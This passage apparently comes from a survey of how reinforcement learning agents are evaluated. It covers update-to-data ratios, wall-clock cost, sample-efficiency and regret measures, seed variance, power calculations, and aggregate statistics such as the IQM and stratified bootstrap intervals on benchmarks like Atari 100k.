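where δ is the cost of one environment step, expressed as an equivalent number of arithmetic operations. For the DeepMind Control Suite they set δ to 10¹⁰, to approximate the running time of their programs. At that price the cheetah is cheaper to train with one update per step than with eight. The two ratios cost the same when a step is worth about 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations. If steps are far more expensive, say 10¹³ operations each, eight updates per step reduce the total cost by about 28%, because computation then hardly matters.

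The best ratio also depends on the budget. Rybkin and colleagues found that it falls as the budget, and with it the achievable return, increases. On their Isaac Gym task, in which a robot arm pushes an object, the fitted exponent is −0.57, so an agent with four times the budget should make slightly less than half as many updates per step.

When fitted to the smaller budgets, the budget formula predicted the best ratio for the two largest budgets well. The formulas are therefore useful for planning an experiment, but they describe data without a theory behind them. The fits use fairly small networks and a limited range of ratios, such as 1 to 8 for the Control Suite. The measured D is the point at which an agent first reaches the target, so the formula doesn't account for any later fall in return.

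### Wall-clock time and parallel simulators

An agent that alternates between acting and learning on one machine takes roughly

training time = steps × (time per step + σ × time per update)

We can compare how long agents A and B take to reach a return of 55 by assuming that an update takes 10 milliseconds. A reaches it after 200,000 steps and B, by interpolation, after about 283,000.

| Time per environment step | A (8 updates per step) | B (1 update per step) |
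|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond (fast simulator) | 4.5 hours | 52 minutes |
| 1 second (physical robot) | 60 hours | 79 hours |

B ranks first on a time axis in the simulator, where updates take most of the time. On the robot, steps take nearly all the time, so the ranking is the same as on the step axis.

Running many simulators at once further reduces the time each step takes. Kim and colleagues use 1,024 copies of the environment to train FlashSAC, a version of the control algorithm SAC. The agent makes only two updates for every 1,024 steps, but each update is large because it uses 2,048 transitions and the networks have 2.5 million weights, compared with the 0.2 to 0.5 million common for such agents. The table compares FlashSAC with three versions of Rainbow.

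| Agent | Environment steps | Updates per step | Batch size | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, original settings | 50 million | 1/4 | 32 | about 12.5 million |
| Rainbow, van Hasselt and colleagues | 100,000 | 1 | 32 | about 98,000 |
| Rainbow, Kielak | 100,000 | 8 | 32 | about 640,000 |
| FlashSAC, Kim and colleagues | 50 million | 2/1,024 | 2,048 | about 98,000 |

FlashSAC makes almost the same number of updates as van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow but takes 500 times as many steps. A step count alone is therefore a poor measure of the amount of learning, although the tasks are too different to compare the returns.

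Kim and colleagues used a single graphics processor to compare FlashSAC with PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates and collects new data. FlashSAC learned a walk that worked on a physical humanoid robot after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, while PPO took about 3 hours. Learning to climb stairs took FlashSAC about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20. On simpler tasks, such as walking on four legs or handling objects with a gripper, FlashSAC was only slightly better. When the researchers varied the update-to-data ratio and plotted return against time, lower ratios gave faster learning, whereas on a step axis one would expect higher ratios to do so.

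Methods that need fewer steps can still be very slow. In *MATCHA*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to search through possible future actions. They note that recent model-based methods for such teams can be orders of magnitude slower than model-free ones, and often train for several days. In MAZero, an earlier method of this type, the search runs on the main processor and repeatedly waits for predictions from the graphics processor. MATCHA runs entirely on the graphics processor and uses a new search procedure that processes all candidate branches at once. Averaged over a combat game and a cooking game, it processed 77 frames per second against MAZero's 4.7, which made it 16.3 times as fast. At these rates, a million frames would take less than 4 hours with MATCHA and about 59 with MAZero.

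Ye and colleagues plot returns against both transitions and time, and MATCHA does well on both axes. Their timings also show why a gain measured in hours can be hard to interpret. Training includes searching again from stored situations to get better learning targets. In one combat scenario, this took 0.147 seconds per training step for MAZero, 0.026 for an existing search method run entirely on the graphics processor, and 0.0045 for the new search. Much of the improvement therefore came from moving the work to different hardware, which other methods could also do.

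Counting arithmetic operations avoids some of these problems, since the count doesn't depend on how busy the processor is or who wrote the code. But two methods with equal counts can take very different amounts of time if one can do its operations in parallel and the other has to do them in sequence. A count that covers only the network also leaves out the simulator's computation. Research on language models usually uses optimiser steps or GPU-hours instead.

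### The case for counting environment steps

Hoffman and colleagues give two examples of tasks in which environment steps are the main constraint: those that need a slow physics simulation, and those on a real robot, which is slow and wears out. In such tasks, an agent that reaches the target in half the steps is worth having even if it does ten times as much computation between steps.

A step count is also easier to reproduce than a time. Hoffman and colleagues trained D4PG in a single process and with two and four copies of the environment running in parallel. The curves plotted against steps were nearly identical on all but one very difficult task, but the versions with more copies learned faster when measured by time. A laboratory with slower machines could therefore reproduce only the curves plotted against steps. Timing needs care even on dedicated hardware, so they measure it inside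 the learning process, starting after the first update, to exclude interruptions.

This independence from hardware holds only if the update-to-data ratio is fixed. When acting and learning run as separate processes, a faster network connection or an extra processor can unintentionally change the number of updates per step. Hoffman and colleagues prevent this with a limiter that makes whichever process is ahead wait for the other. Ye and colleagues warn of a similar effect when researchers spread training over several graphics processors. A common method merges the batches from all the processors into one large update, so the ratio falls as processors are added, and the agent may need more steps to learn the same task.

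A curve plotted against steps is much more informative if the paper also gives the update-to-data ratio and the batch size. The right ratio can differ greatly even for one algorithm. For tasks with a single, slower simulator, Kim and colleagues raised FlashSAC's ratio from 2 updates per 1,024 steps to one update per step, a 512-fold increase, and cut the batch from 2,048 transitions to 512.

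## Sample efficiency and the statistics that measure it

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment a method needs to reach a given return. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), Florian Dorner puts a number on it:

sample efficiency = 1 / S

S is the number of environment steps or frames an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score on a chosen task. An algorithm that needs half as many as another is twice as sample-efficient. S depends on the task and the score as well as the algorithm, as the results for agents A and B show. The step counts below are linearly interpolated between measurements.

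| Target return | Steps A needs | Steps B needs | Efficiency of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 233,000 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 167,000 | 267,000 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1.0 |
| 80 | not reached | 400,000 | undefined |

Agent A is three times as sample-efficient as agent B at a return of 20, but no more efficient at 60. Neither figure measures final return, which is higher for B, or training time, which also depends on the number of updates per step. A makes more updates per step than B.

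### Thresholds, areas and fixed budgets

Researchers summarise a curve in three main ways. They count the steps to a threshold, as in the table, read off the return at a fixed budget, or take the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the length of training gives an average return. By the trapezoid rule, which joins the measurements with straight lines and counts the first and last at half weight, the averages are

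A: (0/2 + 40 + 55 + 60 + 60 + 60/2) / 5 = 49

B: (0/2 + 10 + 30 + 60 + 80 + 90/2) / 5 = 45

A therefore has the larger area, even though B finishes higher.

Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, prefer the area to the final return because the area reflects how quickly and consistently an agent improves. It needs no threshold, so it can be calculated even for an agent that improves little. But it combines how fast an agent learns with how high its return gets, which makes a percentage gain hard to interpret. A's area is 9% larger than B's, yet A needs 37% fewer steps to reach 50. Korniak and colleagues report that replaying recent experience more often raised the area by 12.9% in one comparison, which does not mean that the agent needed 12.9% fewer steps.

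The area also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If each return in the example were squared, the averages would be 2,725 for A and 3,010 for B, so B would lead. The number of steps needed to reach a threshold would stay the same at the measured points, because an agent reaches 3,600 on the new scale exactly when it reaches 60 on the old one. Dorner chose to hold the score constant for a related reason. Needing half as many samples has an obvious meaning, but it is unclear whether twice the score means twice the performance.

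Thresholds do not make different tasks comparable, however. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often the learner meets each situation. In the simplest case of his model, the learner masters a situation the first time it meets it and never forgets. If K situations are equally likely, the expected share it has mastered after t encounters is

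L(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵗ

To master 90% of K situations, the learner needs about 230 encounters when K is 100 and about 2,300 when K is 1,000. Its measured sample efficiency therefore differs by a factor of ten, although the learner is the same. The model leaves out generalisation between situations, so it is only a rough guide to neural networks.

### Sample complexity and regret

Theorists use two related quantities. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, J* for the best possible expected return, and πₙ for the policy an algorithm has after n steps. Its sample complexity is the smallest number of steps n that guarantees

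P(J* − J(πₙ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every environment in a given class. In words, the policy is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. (Some theorists instead count the steps on which the agent's policy is worse than this.)

A reward curve cannot estimate this number, because the guarantee has to cover the hardest environment in the class and the curve comes from a single environment. With enough runs, researchers could measure how many steps it takes for 95% of the runs to come within ε of the best known return. This would be useful for that task, but it would not show how the algorithm performs on other tasks, and the best known return may be well below J*.

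Regret is the reward an agent loses while it learns. Over K episodes it is

Regret(K) = Σ (J* − J(πₖ)), summed over k = 1, …, K

where πₖ is the policy the agent actually follows in episode k, exploration included. On a plot of training return against episodes, regret is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at J*. A curve can therefore estimate it if J* is known. Suppose every episode in the running example lasts 1,000 steps and the best possible return is 100. Over 500 episodes, A loses 500 × (100 − 49) = 25,500 and B loses 500 × (100 − 45) = 27,500. The difference of 2,000 does not depend on J*, so a reader can compare the regret of two agents without knowing the best possible return.

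The returns of A and B are evaluation returns, though, so these sums leave out whatever the agents lose by exploring. Korniak and colleagues relate their area statistic to regret, but it also leaves out this loss because they evaluate their policies without exploration noise.

### When the yardstick depends on the other methods

Many papers set the threshold or the scale from their own results. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents SCORER, which splits an agent's network into a part that processes observations and a part that estimates the value of actions, and trains the first part faster. To measure speed on eight small grid-world tasks, the paper sets the threshold at 99% of the best performance of any run of any method.

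Under this rule, A's result depends on which methods it is compared with. If the others are all weaker, the best return is 60, the threshold is 59.4, and A reaches it after 288,000 steps. Adding B raises the threshold to 89.1, which A never reaches. A third agent with a return of 120 would raise it to 118.8, which B would not reach either. Extra runs can also raise the threshold, since it depends on the single best run. This problem is more serious in tasks with no maximum return than in the grid-world tasks, where it probably had little effect because the best return was always 1.00, the highest possible.

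Martinez and colleagues average the number of steps over successful runs only, which can favour an unreliable method. Suppose five of a method's ten runs reach the threshold at 200,000 steps and the other five at 800,000, for an average of 500,000. A second method also has five runs that succeed at 200,000, but its other five fail. Its average is 200,000, so it looks two and a half times as fast even though it is worse. Readers therefore also need the success rate, which Martinez and colleagues report. In a task with moving obstacles, for example, 83% of SCORER's runs succeeded, compared with 73% of the standard agent's.

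For a set of simplified Atari games, they use fixed thresholds instead. These are their results for *Breakout* with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of action values:

| Target return | Steps, Double DQN | Steps, with SCORER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 42.4 million | 4.2 million | 10.1 |
| 20 | 43.8 million | 5.9 million | 7.4 |
| 25 | 62.3 million | 12.7 million | 4.9 |

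Martinez and colleagues describe the gain in *Breakout* as an order of magnitude, but for this agent it is that large only at the lowest target. All three targets are far below the final returns, which were about 36 for Double DQN and 64 with SCORER. Still, a later paper could use the same three targets and compare its results directly. Dorner recommends that researchers do this by reporting how many samples an agent needs to reach scores that earlier papers have used.

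The area has the same problem when researchers scale it by the best score in their own study. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) sets the random baseline to 0 and the highest return of any compared algorithm to 1, averages over training, and calls the result "within-study relative". Adding a method with a higher peak shrinks every area on that task by the same factor, which preserves the ranking on a single task but can reverse it across several. In an invented extension of the example, A and B also learn a second task, where their average returns are 45 and 50 and the best return is 100. A new agent, C, then reaches 200 on the second task only.

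| Scaled area | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First task (best return 90) | 0.544 | 0.500 |
| Second task (best return 100) | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Mean without C | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Second task (best return 200) | 0.225 | 0.250 |
| Mean with C | 0.385 | 0.375 |

B leads until C joins the comparison, and then A does, although neither has changed.

The reported gain also depends on how researchers average across games. Pleiss and colleagues modified Double DQN to learn mainly from transitions on which its current network and an older copy agree. On ten Atari games, the median gain in peak score was 38%. The mean scaled area rose from 0.174 to 0.323, a gain of 85%. Averaging the ten games' percentage gains in area instead gives 152%. *Bowling* contributes 45 percentage points of that because its area started at 0.035. Pleiss and colleagues report all three figures and prefer 85% to 152% because it is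 more conservative. All three are uncertain because they come from one run per game.

Scores on a scale fixed in advance do not depend on competitors. Korniak and colleagues use constants supplied with their benchmark. In one walking task, for example, a random policy's return of 2.4 is scored as 0 and the success level of 700 is scored as 1. Lintunen and Machado use human-normalised scores and report both the area under the reward curve for all of training and the average score over the last tenth. Areas on a fixed scale can be compared between papers as long as the training budgets match.

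### Dorner's measurement of progress

Dorner used thresholds to estimate how fast the field was improving. He collected papers on Atari and simulated control tasks and used their published curves, rather than new experiments, to find how many samples each algorithm needed to first reach a given score. For each publication, he recorded the lowest count achieved up to that point, then fitted an exponential trend to these records. On Atari, he used the median human-normalised score over 57 games and set the thresholds at the levels reached by DQN and three of its successors.

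| Atari target | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Gain over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months | 44-fold |
| Double DQN | 10 months | 64-fold |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months | 16-fold |
| C51 | 18 months | 10-fold |

The last column is calculated from the doubling times and shows how much the choice of target matters. For simulated control, doubling times were 5 to 24 months for agents that receive the state as numbers and 4 to 9 months for agents that receive camera images.

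Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress in final Atari scores came from using more samples. Between 2015 and the time of the study, the largest amount of training per game grew from 200 million frames to 90 billion. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with unlimited frames, but only every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million.

He acknowledges that returns fluctuate, so the first crossing of a threshold may be luck, and that because he tracks records, one lucky or misread result can stand for years. For the C51 target, the record changed only once in three years. He also notes that published curves rarely reached the maximum scores reported in the same papers. The shortfall was especially large for DQN, which may have made later progress look faster.

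The most serious difficulty with Dorner's trend is that early researchers had little reason to save samples. Kielak and van Hasselt's group both retuned Rainbow for small sample budgets and improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold. Dorner thinks such results reflect new attention to small budgets more than new ideas. Part of the trend may therefore reflect a change in what researchers were trying to do, and gains from tuning are likely to run out. The trend can't continue indefinitely in any case, because naive extrapolation implied that within six and a half years an agent would learn to walk passably in the Control Suite from a single sample.

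The effect of the threshold may differ between fields. On Atari, progress was slowest for the two highest thresholds, but *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) warns that a low threshold tends to underestimate progress in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still cited Dorner's figures for reinforcement learning, and no later estimate of the same kind appears to have been published.

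### Results on Atari 100k

Most later work on sample efficiency in Atari compares scores after a fixed amount of play, rather than the amount of play needed to reach a fixed score. Atari 100k allows two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the professional tester had before setting the human reference scores. A normalised score of 1 therefore means human performance after a similar amount of play, although the benchmark's 26 games exclude those that need advanced exploration.

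Two agents have reached about this level on average. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. BBF is model-free and combines a large network with frequent updates and periodic resets of some of its weights. *MINT* (2026) lists their published results side by side, including the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of all scores:

| Agent | Runs per game | Median | IQM | Mean |
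|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 3 | 1.116 | 1.020 | 1.945 |
| BBF | 50 | 0.883 | 1.034 | 2.232 |

EfficientZero leads by the median and BBF by the mean, while their IQMs are almost equal. An agent can also average above 1 without matching the human in most games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an IQM of 1.045 for BBF, but human-level scores in only 12 of the 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2, a successor to EfficientZero, as the best agent on the benchmark.

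Agents with equal scores at 100,000 steps can need very different amounts of computation. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster*, the paper that introduced BBF, it performs about as well as EfficientZero with at least four times less running time. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* used more computation to get higher scores from the same experience. Its agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five BBF networks and averages their estimates. With two updates per step, it had an IQM of 0.96, against 0.84 for a single BBF at the same setting, but needed about eight times as many GPU-hours. (BBF's higher published scores come from eight updates per step.) Size alone did not explain the gain, since a single BBF network enlarged to slightly more weights than the five together scored only 0.72. The enlarged network also took 14 times as long to train as the original.

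## How much separate training runs differ

When two algorithms have only a handful of runs each, a gap between their average scores may be due to chance. How likely that is depends on how much the runs vary and how many there are.

### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to run as a simulated half-cheetah. All ten used the algorithm TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) with the same settings and differed only in their random seed. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward curve. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

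The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. Here there was none, so the result was a false positive. (The experiment is famous enough to attract errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists TD3 and SAC among the algorithms in the paper, but Henderson and colleagues tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR.)

The reported p-value is hard to interpret because Henderson and colleagues describe the test as an average over all of training without explaining how they averaged. A single t-test comparing five returns with five others would give a p-value of about 0.00002 for t = −9.09. There are also 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them put most of the good runs in one group, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but doesn't measure how often this happens.

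Testing along the whole curve adds less evidence than it seems to, because an agent that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next. If m points on a curve all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is worth only this many independent measurements:

m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 points and ρ = 0.9, each run provides 100 / 90.1, or about 1.1, independent measurements. Five runs then provide about 5.5, and a test that treated all 500 points as independent would use a standard error 9.5 times too small. Distant points on a real curve are less correlated than neighbouring ones, so the formula somewhat underestimates the number of independent measurements. Still, a test along the curve is mainly useful for locating where two groups of runs separate, and it can't replace additional runs.

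The same problem arises when researchers test a language model on many questions. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compares two ways of training a model that reads images. The new method gained 1.0 point with one seed and 0.7 with the other. Pooling 21,342 answers to individual questions gives p = 0.00027, but the paper warns that such tests compare particular checkpoints and that two seeds are too few to show a distribution. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise counts training seeds, not its 200 evaluation questions, as the units of replication.

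### How often identical agents seem to differ

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) opens with a similarly misleading comparison. Two sets of five runs on the half-cheetah task differed significantly (p = 0.031), although both used the same implementation of DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a method for controlling simulated robots.

They used Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to vary by different amounts:

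t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here x̄ is the average score of an algorithm's runs, s is their standard deviation, and n is the number of runs per algorithm. They also tried a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement and recalculates the difference between the algorithms' averages. The middle 95% of these differences is a confidence interval. If it excludes zero, the difference counts as significant.

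To estimate the rate of false positives, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one version of DDPG, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested each pair of groups for a difference. Because all the runs used the same algorithm, a test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of the pairs. With five runs per group, Welch's test found one in slightly more than 5% of pairs, and the bootstrap in about 10%. Five runs often miss part of the range of outcomes, and the bootstrap only resamples those same runs. Colas and colleagues therefore prefer Welch's test, with a threshold stricter than 5%, and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

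The risk of a false positive grows with the number of comparisons. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests.

### How many runs a comparison needs

With too few runs, researchers can also miss a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and the other by adding noise to its network's weights. Five runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1).

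They calculated that a true difference of this size would go undetected 51% of the time with five runs per version, and 19% of the time with ten. These figures are for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. For a two-sided test, the same method gives about 68% and 31%. With ten runs of each version, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

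A simpler formula gives the number of runs needed. If each run's score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided 5% test requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To pass this test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the true difference Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

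n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to language models. In its experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Five runs per method can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more.

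The standard deviation in this formula has to come from separate training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from having few test questions. Cutting σ to a third cuts n to a ninth, so reducing the variation between runs can save a lot of computing time.

Other language-model experiments have shown much less variation than Verma's. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points for its agents. In *WinDOM* (2026), the best and worst of three runs differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula gives about 4 runs per method to detect a 2-point gain. In practice a few more are needed, because the formula assumes σ is known.

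These low figures may understate how much runs differ. Each comes from three runs, and if scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6.3. In *MLToolBench* and *WinDOM*, all the runs also started from the same partly trained model, so the figures leave out any variation from earlier training. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs for estimating the standard deviation. In one of their examples, an estimate 40% too low reduced the calculated number of runs needed from 17 to 7.

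Even a small standard deviation can matter when the gain is also small. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, with a modified version called Cue-GRPO. The table gives the percentage of competition mathematics problems solved in a single attempt.

| Seed | GRPO | Cue-GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 |
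| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 8.2 | 8.4 | +0.1 |

Cue-GRPO's apparent gain of 1 point in the main experiment almost disappears when the other two seeds are included. When the models had 256 attempts per problem, however, Cue-GRPO led on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

### Averages over many games

Benchmarks such as Atari 100k combine scores from many games, which changes the statistical problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k. The algorithms were DrQ, CURL, SPR and the two retuned versions of Rainbow, DER (by van Hasselt's group) and OTR (by Kielak). Including a variant of DrQ and some extra runs, they did 18,200 training runs, which took at least 2,400 days of GPU time.

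They then simulated smaller studies by drawing between 3 and 100 runs per game, with replacement, from the full set. They repeated each draw 100,000 times to see how much a published score could have varied by chance. The usual summary was the median of the 26 games' average scores. These medians needed 50 to 100 runs to become reasonably precise, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough. The analysis also suggested that DER may be better than OTR, contrary to the published scores.

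With few runs, the median can also be systematically too high or too low. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 in one game and 1.0 in another, and scores 0 or 0.8 with equal probability in a third. The third game's true average is 0.4, which is also the true median across the three games. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.8 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. For SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed by 0.03 from the median with 100, more than a third of SPR's average improvement over the DrQ variant.

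Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM instead, calculated from the pooled scores of all runs in all games. This invented example has two runs in each of four games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Z | 0.8 | 8.0 | 4.40 |

The eight scores, in order, are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 8.0. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle four, 0.5. The median of the game averages is 0.65, and the mean is 1.45 because of the very high score of 8.0. If that score rose to 80, the IQM would stay the same.

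The IQM uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less between small studies. For SPR, the expected IQM changed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the median. However, the IQM can leave out complete failure in the hardest quarter of the games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human performance.

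To show the uncertainty of any such summary, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as the study has, with replacement.
2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, from all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling runs within each game keeps every game in the sample. Because 26 games with 5 runs each provide 130 scores, the method works with fewer runs per game than a bootstrap for a single game. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by drawing small sets from 200 runs of DER and counting how often the interval contained the value for all 200. Accurate intervals took 5 to 10 runs per game for summaries over the whole benchmark, and at least 20 to 30 runs for single-game averages. With 3 runs per game, the stratified intervals were too narrow. The single-game result agrees with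 Colas and colleagues' advice on the bootstrap.

A stratified interval covers only the uncertainty from having few runs. It does not show how well the agent would do on other games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, the intervals became much wider.

A performance profile shows all the scores instead of summarising them. For each threshold τ, it plots the share of scores above τ:

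F(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / (M · N)

where M is the number of games and N the number of runs per game. In the example, F(0.5) is 4/8 and F(1) is 2/8. If one agent's profile is above another's everywhere, it is ahead at every level of performance. More often the profiles cross, which means that the ranking depends on whether low or high scores matter more.

Applying these methods to published results weakened several claims. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their authors claimed to have beaten. For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. For several published improvements it was only 50% to 70%, where 50% means no advantage. (Part of some other reported gains came from different scoring rules, as a re-scoring of DER showed.)

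### Significance tests or intervals

Colas and colleagues based their method on a significance test, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against such tests because they reduce the evidence to a yes or no, which people often misread. A non-significant result does not show that two algorithms are equal. With 5 to 15 runs, SPR's advantage over DER was not significant, but more runs confirmed it. Even a trivially small difference also becomes significant with enough runs.

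A comparison by Henderson and colleagues supports this objection. On a simulated walking task, ACKTR's average return was about 44% higher than DDPG's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). The 95% interval for the percentage difference ran from −81% to +112%. The experiment could therefore hardly distinguish a large loss from a large gain, so the high p-value doesn't show that the algorithms perform about equally well.

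Checking whether an interval for the difference excludes zero is itself a significance test, and Colas and colleagues use intervals in this way. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues call a result significant when the interval for the probability of improvement excludes 50%. Reporting the interval is better because it also shows the size of the effect. But researchers still need a power calculation like the one above to decide how many runs to plan, because the interval is calculated only after the experiment.

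### Spread between runs and uncertainty about the mean

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual confidence interval for the mean of n runs:

x̄ ± t · s / √n

The multiplier t depends on n and comes from a standard table. As n grows, the interval shrinks towards zero, while the standard deviation s settles near a fixed value. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) makes the same distinction and suggests reporting both quantities where appropriate, but its formula uses 1.96 for t, which suits large samples. With five runs, the correct multiplier is 2.78, and an interval based on 1.96 contains the true mean only about 88% of the time.

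Tanaka and Mahmood argue that researchers often report uncertainty about the mean when readers need to know the spread across runs. Someone who plans to train a single agent wants to know how badly that run might go. Adding more runs would narrow the confidence interval without making the next run more reliable.

One study trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs of each algorithm per task. Many of the resulting distributions were lopsided or had two peaks. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test for normality, found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of them. This percentage depends partly on the number of runs, since 100 runs can reveal small departures that would hardly matter in practice. But some departures were large. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean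 did not include the failed runs.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 70 of 100 runs have a return of 800 and the other 30 have a return of 0:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 560 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | about 490 to 630 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | about 190 to 930 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 |

No run has a return near the mean, and the confidence interval contains none of the runs. The standard deviation band excludes every failed run and extends above the best run. Only the percentiles show that an agent may learn nothing.

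Tanaka and Mahmood therefore measure spread with what they call min-max IPR-90, where IPR stands for inter-percentile range:

IPR-90 = 100% × (P₉₅ − P₅) / (maximum − minimum)

P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, and the denominator is the range of possible returns for the task. If returns can go from 0 to 1,000, the example has an IPR-90 of 80%. For tasks without known limits, Tanaka and Mahmood use the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments, so the IPR-90 values for those tasks are harder to compare across studies.

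On 21 Control Suite tasks, the average IPR-90 was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, an agent that plans with a learned model. These averages exclude 27 other tasks on which at least one of the four algorithms compared did badly even in its better runs, because runs that all fail have a small spread. A low IPR-90 is therefore desirable only if the typical return is high. On five Atari games, Rainbow scored far higher than DQN but varied almost as much, with an IPR-90 of 14% compared with 17% for DQN.

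One proposal for reward curves is to draw every run faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so that each highlighted line is a real run. An average curve can have a shape that no individual run had. For example, if half the agents learn a task suddenly, each at a different time, and the others never learn it, the average rises gradually to half the maximum reward.

Percentiles need many runs as well. Five runs have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of including none from the worst 5%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that if none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%, and the same applies to failures. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their measure is less suitable where each run is very expensive, as with large language models.

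### What two, three or five runs can show

With faster simulators, researchers can directly measure how much extra runs help. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks involving safety limits. They calculated the 95% confidence interval for each final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean. The table compares their averages with the width given by the interval's formula.

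| Runs | Multiplier t | Half-width in standard deviations (t/√n) | Average half-width in CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 22% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |

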